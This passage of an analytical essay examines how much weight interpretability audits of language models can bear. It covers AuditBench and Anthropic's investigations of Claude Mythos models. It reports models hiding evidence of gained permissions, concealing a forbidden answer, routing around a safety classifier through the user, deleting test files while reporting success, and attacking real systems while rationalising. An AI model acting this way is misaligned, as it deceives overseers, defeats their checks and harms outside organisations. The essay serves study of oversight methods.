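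In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find. Cedar was trained directly to underperform, so it didn't have to reason about when or how to do it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that had to work this out itself might reveal its plan in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt to resist the audit.

The way a fault is planted greatly affects how often audits succeed, even when the planted behaviour is the same. Averaged over all tools, the investigator in AuditBench succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest kind of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. A sensitivity figure from one kind of planted fault could therefore be much too high or much too low for a natural fault.

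Some AuditBench models also had an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI grader scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour they had not planted. In about 20% of the transcripts they sampled, the model continued past the end of its answer and invented a reply from the user. They traced this to an error in the training data, corrected it and retrained the affected models. In the worst-affected model, the share of test responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The grader had also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of them, and they appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new responses.

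## Internal evidence in two investigations of Claude models

The organisers of an auditing game can reveal afterwards which models they tampered with, but investigators who look inside a model trained in the usual way have no such answer to check their findings against. Anthropic published two investigations of normally trained models in 2026. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described a search of the model's activations during training and closer studies of individual episodes. In September, the company used related tools to investigate why Claude models had attacked real computer systems.

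### Searching Mythos Preview's training transcripts

For the search, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Staff listed concepts of concern in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and awareness of tests. An automated pipeline found features for each concept by comparing texts that involved it with similar texts that did not. Staff then added features they had noticed while studying particular transcripts.

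For each feature, the pipeline flagged transcripts where the feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The company removed groups where the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, and people read the most concerning of the rest.

Using a feature's peak activation accounts for the many tokens in a transcript, but only if the calibration transcripts are about as long as the ones searched. In a transcript ten times as long, a harmless feature has roughly ten times as many chances to pass the threshold, which could raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9.6%.

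The number of features matters even more, and Anthropic does not give it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there were 50 and that they fired independently. The share of ordinary transcripts with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the 50 features formed ten groups whose members always fired together, the share of ordinary transcripts flagged by at least one feature would be only 9.6%. A flag from one feature chosen beforehand can have a likelihood ratio of up to 100, because 1% of ordinary transcripts pass its threshold. Knowing only that at least one of 50 independent features fired gives a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5. Most of the separation of misconduct from noise therefore has to happen in the later stages, and the system card doesn't report how many transcripts entered or left any of them.

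The features that staff added later have a further problem. If a feature was picked because it fired in a troubling transcript, its firing there is not new evidence about that transcript. The feature can still help find new cases.

### Guilt over emptied files

Anthropic describes three of the many episodes the search found. In one, Mythos Preview looked through the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and found it. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active at the time. In another, it couldn't complete a task in a web browser with the tools it had, so it opened a different application and ran commands from there. Features for snooping and bypassing security were active while it did this.

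Anyone with the transcripts can confirm these acts by reading them, so the size of the search is no reason to doubt that they happened. The motive is less certain, because a model might look for grading criteria either to cheat or to find out what the task required. The feature's label suggests cheating, but staff were reading this transcript, out of an unknown number, because of that label.

The interpretation of the remaining episode depends almost entirely on a feature's label. A code change required Mythos Preview to delete some files, but a bug in the training setup had left it without a deletion tool. The model emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worried that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it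 represented doing so as morally wrong.

That is a reasonable concern for a developer, who can easily leave an episode out of training. But the activation is weak evidence that the model thought it was doing wrong. The missing tool was an accident, and about 1% of ordinary transcripts would pass the feature's threshold anyway. The feature might also respond to destroying data, or to working around an obstacle. Anthropic could test this by running the same task with a statement that emptying the files is fine, which should lower the activation if the feature's label is right.

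### Cover-ups already visible in the transcripts

In those three episodes, staff found the transcript through a feature. Anthropic also examined two internal coding sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview had visibly broken a rule and then obscured what they had done. For these sessions, the investigators started with a documented act and used the features to interpret it.

In one session, the model gained permissions it was not supposed to have and arranged for the evidence to disappear afterwards. It gave an innocent reason in a code comment, writing that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation fired during the cleanup, and an activation verbalizer described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other session, the model's instructions prohibited reading database records that contained the answer to its task. The model saw the answer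 by accident, submitted it without disclosing that it had seen it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

In that second session, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the careless query that exposed the answer, but features for cheating fired strongly once the answer had appeared. This comparison is useful because a feature that fired throughout would have shown little. But by then the model was also reasoning openly in its text about how to look plausible, so a feature that only tracks words about suspicion could show much the same pattern. The internal evidence adds more in the permissions case, where the code comment was ambiguous, although the model had already called its own plan "sneaky".

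Investigators who start from a known act are still searching, because they choose which active features to report. If 200 features are active on a token and 1 label in 500 sounds sinister, a harmless token will have at least one active feature with a sinister-sounding label about a third of the time. Anthropic does not say how many active features its staff passed over. The features it reports were active on the passages where the concealment happened, and the verbalizer gave similar descriptions, though both tools use the same model's activations.

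The two tools gave conflicting results for another session. A safety classifier had stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then planned to have the user add the setting instead. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

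That reading is sensible and could also apply to the cover-ups. The introduction to the system card's alignment assessment is much less careful. It lists several episodes, apparently including this one, and says that internal evidence indicates the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". It does not mention that one of the tools gave evidence to the contrary.

### Steering transgression features

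Steering experiments make it even harder to infer intent from an active feature. When Anthropic amplified the feature for unsafe and risky code, Mythos Preview searched for forbidden credentials less often because it refused more often. In some other settings, amplifying such features moderately made misconduct more frequent, and only stronger amplification reduced it.

Anthropic thinks such features represent disapproval as well as the idea of an act. To support this, it compared the risky-code feature with directions for many emotions. The ten most similar were all negative, led by hatred, disgust and rage. But the overlap was small, since the highest cosine similarity was 0.13 and identical directions would have a similarity of 1.

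The monitoring pipeline flags only the highest activation peaks, so if strong activation tends to precede a refusal, some flagged transcripts will show the model behaving well. Steering can push activations beyond their normal range, so strong activation may not precede refusals in ordinary use. Anthropic could check by counting refusals among the flagged transcripts. It also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training, so the result of a steering test on one version of the model may not hold for the next.

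In a broader experiment, the company took transcripts that led up to a destructive act, such as the model deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete, and cut them off just before the act. It then steered the model with many emotions, personality traits and features. Steering toward feeling peaceful or relaxed made destructive acts more frequent, while steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less frequent, apparently because the model stopped to deliberate.

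Anthropic calls this result somewhat unexpected and explained it only after seeing it. A check without steering makes the finding more credible, because it could easily have gone the other way. In that check, positive emotions were more active before destructive acts than before harmless turns in similar transcripts. Anthropic doesn't say how many directions it tested, so readers can't work out how many would have seemed to matter by chance.

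### Whether the model recognised tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. To look for such recognition, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's turns in automated audits, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. A grader then checked whether the verbalizer's output described the situation as a test. Counting both these descriptions and open remarks by the model, 7.6% of turns showed some awareness of a test, and in most of them the model's text didn't mention it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, seven turns (roughly 0.3%) showed any awareness.

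This is one of the best controls in the system card. It shows that the verbalizer doesn't describe everything as a test, and the almost thirtyfold gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. It supports the claim that the audits produced far more of these descriptions than ordinary coding did.

This comparison does not show that the model believed it was in a test. The audits included a request to buy weapons-grade uranium and a user who seemed suicidal, while the real sessions were about code. The verbalizer may describe any dramatic conversation as a test, and Anthropic warns that false signs of test awareness could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A better control would use real high-stakes conversations. Another would check whether a separate model that read only the audit transcripts picked out the same turns.

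Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. The system card gives four examples that both tools flagged, counting the top 5% of the probe's scores as flags. If the verbalizer flags 7% of turns, both tools would flag about 35 of every 10,000 turns by chance. Four examples are therefore poor evidence that the tools detect the same thing.

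Anthropic got stronger evidence by suppressing three directions related to test awareness in an early version of the model. Misbehaviour in the audits rose moderately, with the largest increase in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Random directions mostly had smaller effects or no clear effect. Something connected with recognising tests therefore seems to restrain the model somewhat, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how often the verbalizer is right about a particular turn.

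In one training episode, the model had instructions to repair failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected the autoencoder's feature dictionary was too small.

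That may be right, since dictionaries do miss concepts. But the instructions had also told the model that most of its reward came from making the tests pass, so descriptions that mention grading may only reflect the prompt. A second tool also provides less confirmation if investigators count its results when they match the first tool's but explain them away when it finds nothing.

### Whether Mythos 5 doubted its own explanation

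The September assessment began with undisputed break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Either it believed this and had badly misread the evidence, or it had doubts that it left out of its written reasoning, which would give developers more reason to distrust what such models write.

Anthropic looked for hidden doubts with two tools, a natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text. Anthropic notes that natural language autoencoders can confabulate and that the lens gives only scores for single words.

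The lens showed slightly more signs of uncertainty in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of token positions in those sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. About 70% of the high scores would therefore have been expected anyway. The model might also have been uncertain about something else, such as whether its next step would work.

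In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of them, or 19%, the autoencoder's description of the model's activations suggested that the environment was real, although the nearby text did not. But Anthropic reports no background rate for this measure. Each action contains many tokens, and every description is another chance for a false hit. If 1 description in 500 wrongly suggested a real environment, and staff read 100 descriptions per action, about 18% of actions would have at least one false hit. These numbers are invented, but they show that chance alone could produce a figure close to 19%, so the result is weak evidence without a control.

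The environment was also partly real, so a verbalizer's description could be correct about the environment without revealing what Mythos 5 believed. When separate copies of the model were shown each tool output from the incident in isolation, they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. A verbalizer, normally a trained copy of the same model, might recognise a real website from the activations and mention it, whatever the original model had concluded.

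A good baseline would be a similar exercise inside a proper simulation, where the model is right to call everything simulated. If the descriptions still suggested a real environment in a fifth of such actions, the 44 cases would provide almost no evidence.

### Signs of rationalisation

Anthropic also paused copies of the incident transcripts at various points and asked the models what they were doing. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. The researchers counted an answer as showing stable signs of rationalisation if at least three of five autoencoder runs each found signs of it on at least ten tokens. Of the 2,430 answers, 103 (4%) met this threshold. In one case, the autoencoder described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

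Repeating the run guards against random confabulation, but not against a mistake the tool makes every time. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that the descriptions might simply have summarised the model's text. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have carried on with the task afterwards.

The choice of rule could greatly change how many answers pass. If every run independently had an 18% chance of finding signs on ten tokens, about 22% of answers would pass in at least two runs out of five, about 4% in at least three, and about 0.5% in at least four. Anthropic does not say whether it fixed the rule in advance.

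The other case that Anthropic examined internally involved an unreleased research model. Staff asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those answers it still continued the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plan. Ten of those 210 answers (5%) showed stable signs of rationalisation.

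This time, for comparison, Anthropic examined answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signs of rationalisation. It doesn't say how many answers it examined. If they were the 15 left over from the 225, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs even if the true rate were the same 5%. Anthropic would need at least 62 answers to bring that chance below 5%. Even a larger comparison wouldn't rule out the innocent explanation, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing.

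In the research model's original transcript, the autoencoder showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, when the model had established that its internet access was real but kept finding reasons to continue. Otherwise, the tools found no evidence that the model was deliberately hiding doubts. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this negative result, which people searching for incriminating evidence can easily leave out.

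### Why Anthropic trusted the models' words more

Anthropic calls the internal results for Mythos 5 only weakly suggestive and inconclusive on their own. It trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. It considers the internal tools more sensitive to technical choices and more open to interpretation.

Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, and it regretted having relied in July on what the models said they believed. Investigators can still learn from what a model writes without accepting it as true. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and staff asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Readers can see that inconsistency without relying on a verbalizer.

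The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the model's input. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, researchers added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations stating that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time, the same as before. When researchers added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet, the model abandoned the original plan every time, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases.

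An AI grader produced these rates, but a consistent grading error would affect both sides of each comparison. Anthropic says it has the most confidence in results of this kind. The conclusion that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly would therefore hold even if every internal finding were a false alarm.

A separate incident supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers at the institute investigated by running simulated versions of the test and questioning the model directly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated.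 It also reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

METR, the independent evaluator, agreed to spend an initial eight weeks investigating the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed part of a different document. The review relied solely on that document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but requested no redactions. The review is therefore not an independent check of the internal evidence.

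### What the investigations disclosed

| | Mythos Preview | Cybersecurity incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Search facts disclosed | Types of concept, the 1% threshold and the stages of review | Counts of actions and answers with a sign, and the rule for a stable sign |
| Missing facts about search size | Numbers of features, transcripts, flags and steering directions | Descriptions per action, words scored with the lens, and any other rules tried |
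| Controls reported | Real coding sessions for test awareness, and random directions for steering | Matched sentences for the lens, and answers that ended in stopping |
| Most useful missing control | The same acts with explicit permission | The same statements in a real simulation |

A corrected conclusion for Mythos Preview would be that a search of unknown size found transcripts in which the model got around restrictions, and that people confirmed this by reading the transcripts. Features with labels such as manipulation and guilt were active, but Anthropic has not reported how often they are active when the model does something similar with permission. The claim that early versions knew they were being deceptive would rest mainly on their written reasoning, and would apply only to sessions where that reasoning was explicit.

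The September conclusions need less correction because Anthropic already described the internal evidence as weak. The main change would be to add that nobody knows how often the tools produce the same signs when a model is sincere. Until someone measures that, the 44 actions and 103 answers justify another experiment but add very little to the case that Mythos 5 concealed doubts.

### How press reports described the incidents

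Press reports focused on the break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the July disclosure and attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) presented the September news as a fourth case of unauthorised access. These claims concern documented acts, so they need no correction for the size of a search.

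Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before it began scanning roughly 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* incorrectly reported that finding them had required the scan.

The same article said the cause was the misconfiguration, "not a model deciding to break out." The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they continued once there was good evidence that their targets were real. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had withdrawn its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures. noze reported that change in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

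## Wording the finding and deciding what to do

Anthropic's accounts of its two investigations omit some figures that readers need to judge the internal evidence, such as the number of features searched. An auditor who supplies those figures can describe a weak hit accurately and still recommend acting on it.

### What a report should contain

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, asks auditors to state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, limitations and reservations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps. A report on a search of internal features also needs more specific entries, which the table fills in for an invented audit of a chatbot.

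| Entry | Invented audit |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The chatbot misleads users without instructions to do so |
| Search | All 32,768 features in one dictionary for one layer, on 500 everyday conversations, with the criteria for a hit fixed in advance |
| Hits | Four features |
| Discarded hits | Three: two fired on fiction and one on news about fraud |
| False-alarm rate | 2 of 100 comparable harmless models still had a hit after the same review |
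| Sensitivity | 10 of 20 models trained to mislead users had a hit after the same review |
| Likelihood ratio | 25, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 106 |
| Fresh tests | On 60 new questions, the remaining feature fired in 36 lies told on instruction and in 6 honest answers. Suppressing it cut the lies from 60 to 41, while suppressing random features cut them to 58 on average |
| Not tested | Other layers, and whether the chatbot lies in ordinary use |

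The discarded hits belong in the report because the false-alarm rate covers the whole process, including the review. If the auditor dismissed hits more readily in models they knew to be harmless, the measured rate would be too low.

*SteerCheck* (2026), a study of steering experiments, has a good example of a full record: a ledger that keeps failed and replaced runs as separate entries. One entry shows that the first version of a detection rule caught 6 of 18 known effects, while the second caught all 18 in the same cases. A reader who saw only the second result wouldn't know that the researchers had revised the rule after it failed on those cases.

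Untested items need an entry too. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which concerns audits of AI research agents, uses four verdicts: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. It also distinguishes inconclusive results caused by an incomplete audit from those caused by statistical uncertainty. The chatbot's other layers are "not evaluated", and readers may assume they are clean if the report doesn't mention them.

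The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity of 50% divided by the false-alarm rate of 2%. The ratio already accounts for the size of the search, because the auditor ran the whole search on every comparison model. The interval uses the same approximation as the interval for Egler and colleagues' counts, and it is too narrow if the 20 deceptive models are copies of one base model.

Readers can then combine the likelihood ratio with their own priors. The report can help by calculating the result for several priors, as the National Academies advise for DNA evidence.

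| Prior probability of the fault | Ratio of 6 | Ratio of 25 | Ratio of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 20% | 52% |
| 10% | 40% | 74% | 92% |

The prior matters much less when the evidence is very strong. In the National Academies' example of a paternity test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, prior odds of 1:10 and 10:1 give probabilities of 99.0% and 99.99%. Laboratories routinely assume even odds and report a single "probability of paternity". An auditor with a ratio of 25 can't do the same, because the choice of prior largely determines the resulting probability.

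### Rewriting an overclaim

Someone summarising the invented audit might write, "We found the model's deception feature." This wording implies that the model has only one such feature, although the audit covered a single layer. It also implies that the "deception" label is established, and readers may well take the sentence to mean that the chatbot deceives people.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question without a precise target. It uses refusals to show what each kind of evidence supports. A correlation supports the claim that researchers can predict refusals from a layer's activations, and an intervention supports the claim that changing those activations changes refusals under the conditions tested. Neither shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible,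 Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head may affect behaviour and carry readable information about a concept, but researchers still need matched interventions before they say what role it plays.

The fresh tests in the invented audit leave another explanation open. Every lie followed an instruction to lie and the honest answers did not, so the feature may track unusual instructions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, not just a favourite. A defensible version would be:

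> We searched 32,768 features in one layer and found one that fires more often when the chatbot lies on instruction than when it answers honestly. Suppressing it prevented about a third of those lies. The feature may track unusual instructions rather than lying. The same search flagged 2 of 100 harmless models and 10 of 20 models trained to mislead users. If 1% of comparable models mislead users unprompted, there is about a 20% chance that this one does, or 6–52% allowing for the small number of models tested. We have not tested it in ordinary use.

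If there is room for only one sentence, the auditor could write, "One of the 32,768 features we searched responds to instructed lies, but we don't know whether the chatbot lies unprompted."

The statement about suppression is causal, so it also depends on assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should list such assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. Here the auditor assumes that suppressing the feature doesn't simply damage the chatbot's ability to follow instructions. If it does, the drop in lies is weak evidence about deception. The comparison with random features partly tests this assumption, and the auditor could also check whether the chatbot still follows harmless instructions when the feature is suppressed.

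These standards apply to an auditor's claims, not to every idea considered during an audit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework.

### When to investigate, delay or accuse

The hit in the earlier worked example had a 13% chance of being the mechanism of a fault. That doesn't justify calling the model deceptive, since the claim would probably be false. It could still justify delaying a release, because the right decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

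Suppose a developer is about to release that model. A month's delay costs $4 million whether or not the model has the fault. If it does, the delay gives staff time to fix it and avoids $50 million of harm. These amounts are invented. Delay is worthwhile when

probability of a fault × $50 million > $4 million

so the threshold is 8%.

A public accusation has different costs and benefits. Suppose that, compared with carefully stating the evidence, a correct accusation does $10 million more good and a false one does $90 million more harm, partly because people take later warnings less seriously. The developer or auditor should then make the accusation only if the probability that it is correct is above 90/(90 + 10), or 90%.

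Investigating is much cheaper. Suppose the follow-up test from the earlier example, with its 80% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, costs $50,000. The developer delays the release only if the test is positive. Catching a real fault saves $46 million after the cost of the delay, while a false positive wastes $4 million. With P for the probability of a fault, the test is worthwhile when

P × 0.8 × $46 million > $0.05 million + (1 − P) × 0.05 × $4 million

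which gives a threshold of about 0.7%.

| Action | Threshold | Worthwhile at 13%? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the follow-up test | 0.7% | Yes |
| Delay the release, if there is no time for the test | 8% | Yes |
| State publicly that the model has the fault | 90% | No |

If the test can finish before the release date, the developer should run it before deciding whether to delay. A positive result would raise the probability from 13% to 71%, which clearly justifies a delay, while a negative result would lower it to about 3%, which is too low to justify one. Testing first is worth about $2 million more on average than delaying at once. If the probability before the test is above about 29%, the developer should delay the release without waiting for the result, because even a negative result would leave the probability near 8% or higher.

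For the invented chatbot, the central estimates were 2.4%, 20% and 74%, depending on the prior. Given the consequences assumed here, each is high enough to justify the test but too low to justify an accusation, so people with very different priors would disagree only about the delay.

A more serious fault lowers the probability at which a delay is worthwhile, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. If the potential harm were $500 million, a delay would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.8%.

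Developers should choose thresholds before a search, because once they have seen the result and a launch is approaching, it is easy to pick one just above it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends that a company's safety framework set out in advance how serious each failure is, who must be told and what response it requires. The proposal also lets the people under audit appeal a finding and has auditors check that the company has fixed the problem.

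### Whether to act on weak hits

Auditors who wait for clear evidence in a model's writing may wait too long. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a concern at Anthropic that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some faults may therefore be detectable in a model's internal features before they appear in a transcript. Follow-up is also cheap compared with the harm it can prevent. In the example above, catching one fault saves $46 million, enough to pay for 920 tests.

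This is a good argument for developing internal tools and checking what they find, but it doesn't make their hits more accurate. Checking too many weak hits can reduce the number of faults reviewers catch. Suppose a strict threshold produces 100 hits a year, 9 of them real, and reviewers recognise 90% of the real ones. A looser threshold produces 1,000 hits, 12 of them real, but the reviewers are so used to false alarms that they recognise only 60%. They catch about eight faults a year under the strict threshold and about seven under the looser one, which takes ten times as much work.

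Public warnings can lose credibility in the same way. An auditor who announced 20 faults a year, each with a 13% chance of being real, would be wrong on average about 17 times. Developers would have good reason to ignore the next announcement, even if it had much better evidence.

Trying to fix a fault that nobody has confirmed is also risky. A developer might retrain the model until the suspicious feature stops firing, which could leave the behaviour unchanged and make the detector useless.

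Weak hits justify private, reversible steps much more easily than public accusations. Auditors should rank hits by probability and potential harm, and send reviewers only as many as they can examine properly. They can still publish a weak hit along with the search's error rates, because reporting that a search flagged a feature is not the same as claiming that the model has a fault.

### When the search finds nothing

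A clean result lowers the probability of a fault, but often only slightly. If the model has the fault, the chance that the search flags its mechanism is cs, the coverage multiplied by the sensitivity, so the chance of missing it is 1 − cs. A clean result also requires no false alarms, but that is about equally likely in faulty and harmless models, so it cancels out. Therefore

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − cs)

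The table shows the probability of a fault after a clean search with a sensitivity of 0.5.

| Chance that the search covers the mechanism (c) | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 0.75% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 0.90% | 9.1% |

Repeating the search can't make up for poor coverage. With 20% coverage, even perfect sensitivity would lower a 10% prior only to 8.2%. To get it down to 1%, the search would have to catch 91% of all such faults, including those whose mechanisms are missing from the dictionary.

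A strict threshold makes hits more convincing but clean results less so. The feature with a true score of 4 passed the Bonferroni threshold for the full dictionary only about a quarter of the time. If a fault's mechanism is that weak, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to only 7.7%, even with complete coverage.

Auditors can plant an effect of known size to measure what a search would have missed. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits that check whether a model scores higher on a benchmark's public questions than on other versions of them. With 200 questions, the main test detected a planted advantage of ten percentage points at least 95% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it detected a five-point advantage only about half the time. The full rule for declaring an advantage was much less sensitive. With fewer than 200 questions, the audit couldn't detect anything, so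 a clean result from an audit that small would be no evidence that the model lacked an advantage.

The planted effects also have to resemble the fault the auditor is worried about. A sensitivity figure needs a false-alarm rate beside it because, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out, a tool can detect every fault by flagging everything. The paper also explains that a second reviewer adds only what it catches among the faults the first missed. Suppose two searches have full coverage and each misses half of all faults. Two clean results lower a 10% prior probability of a fault to 2.7% if the searches' misses are independent, but only to 4.3% if the second search misses 80% of what the first missed.

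Clean results can also hide a worsening trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) considers audits that add the failures they uncover to those already known. Any failure such an audit misses makes the model look better than it is. If detection gets worse as models grow more capable, the audited figure can stay flat while real alignment declines. An auditor who knows the detection rate can estimate the true number of failures by dividing the number found by that rate, but if the audit found none, the estimate is still zero. The auditor then has to report an upper bound, such as the one given by the rule of three, adjusted for missed cases.

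"We found no evidence of deception" omits how likely the search was to find any. A better sentence would be, "We think our dictionary has a 20% chance of containing the relevant deceptive mechanism, and our search would catch about half of the deceptive mechanisms in it, so finding nothing lowers our estimate of a fault from 10% to 9%." OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly explains what its fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where each falls short.

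In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. But the AI Security Institute's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Developers therefore shouldn't release a model mainly because an internal search found nothing incriminating, though they can use an incriminating finding as a reason to look further.
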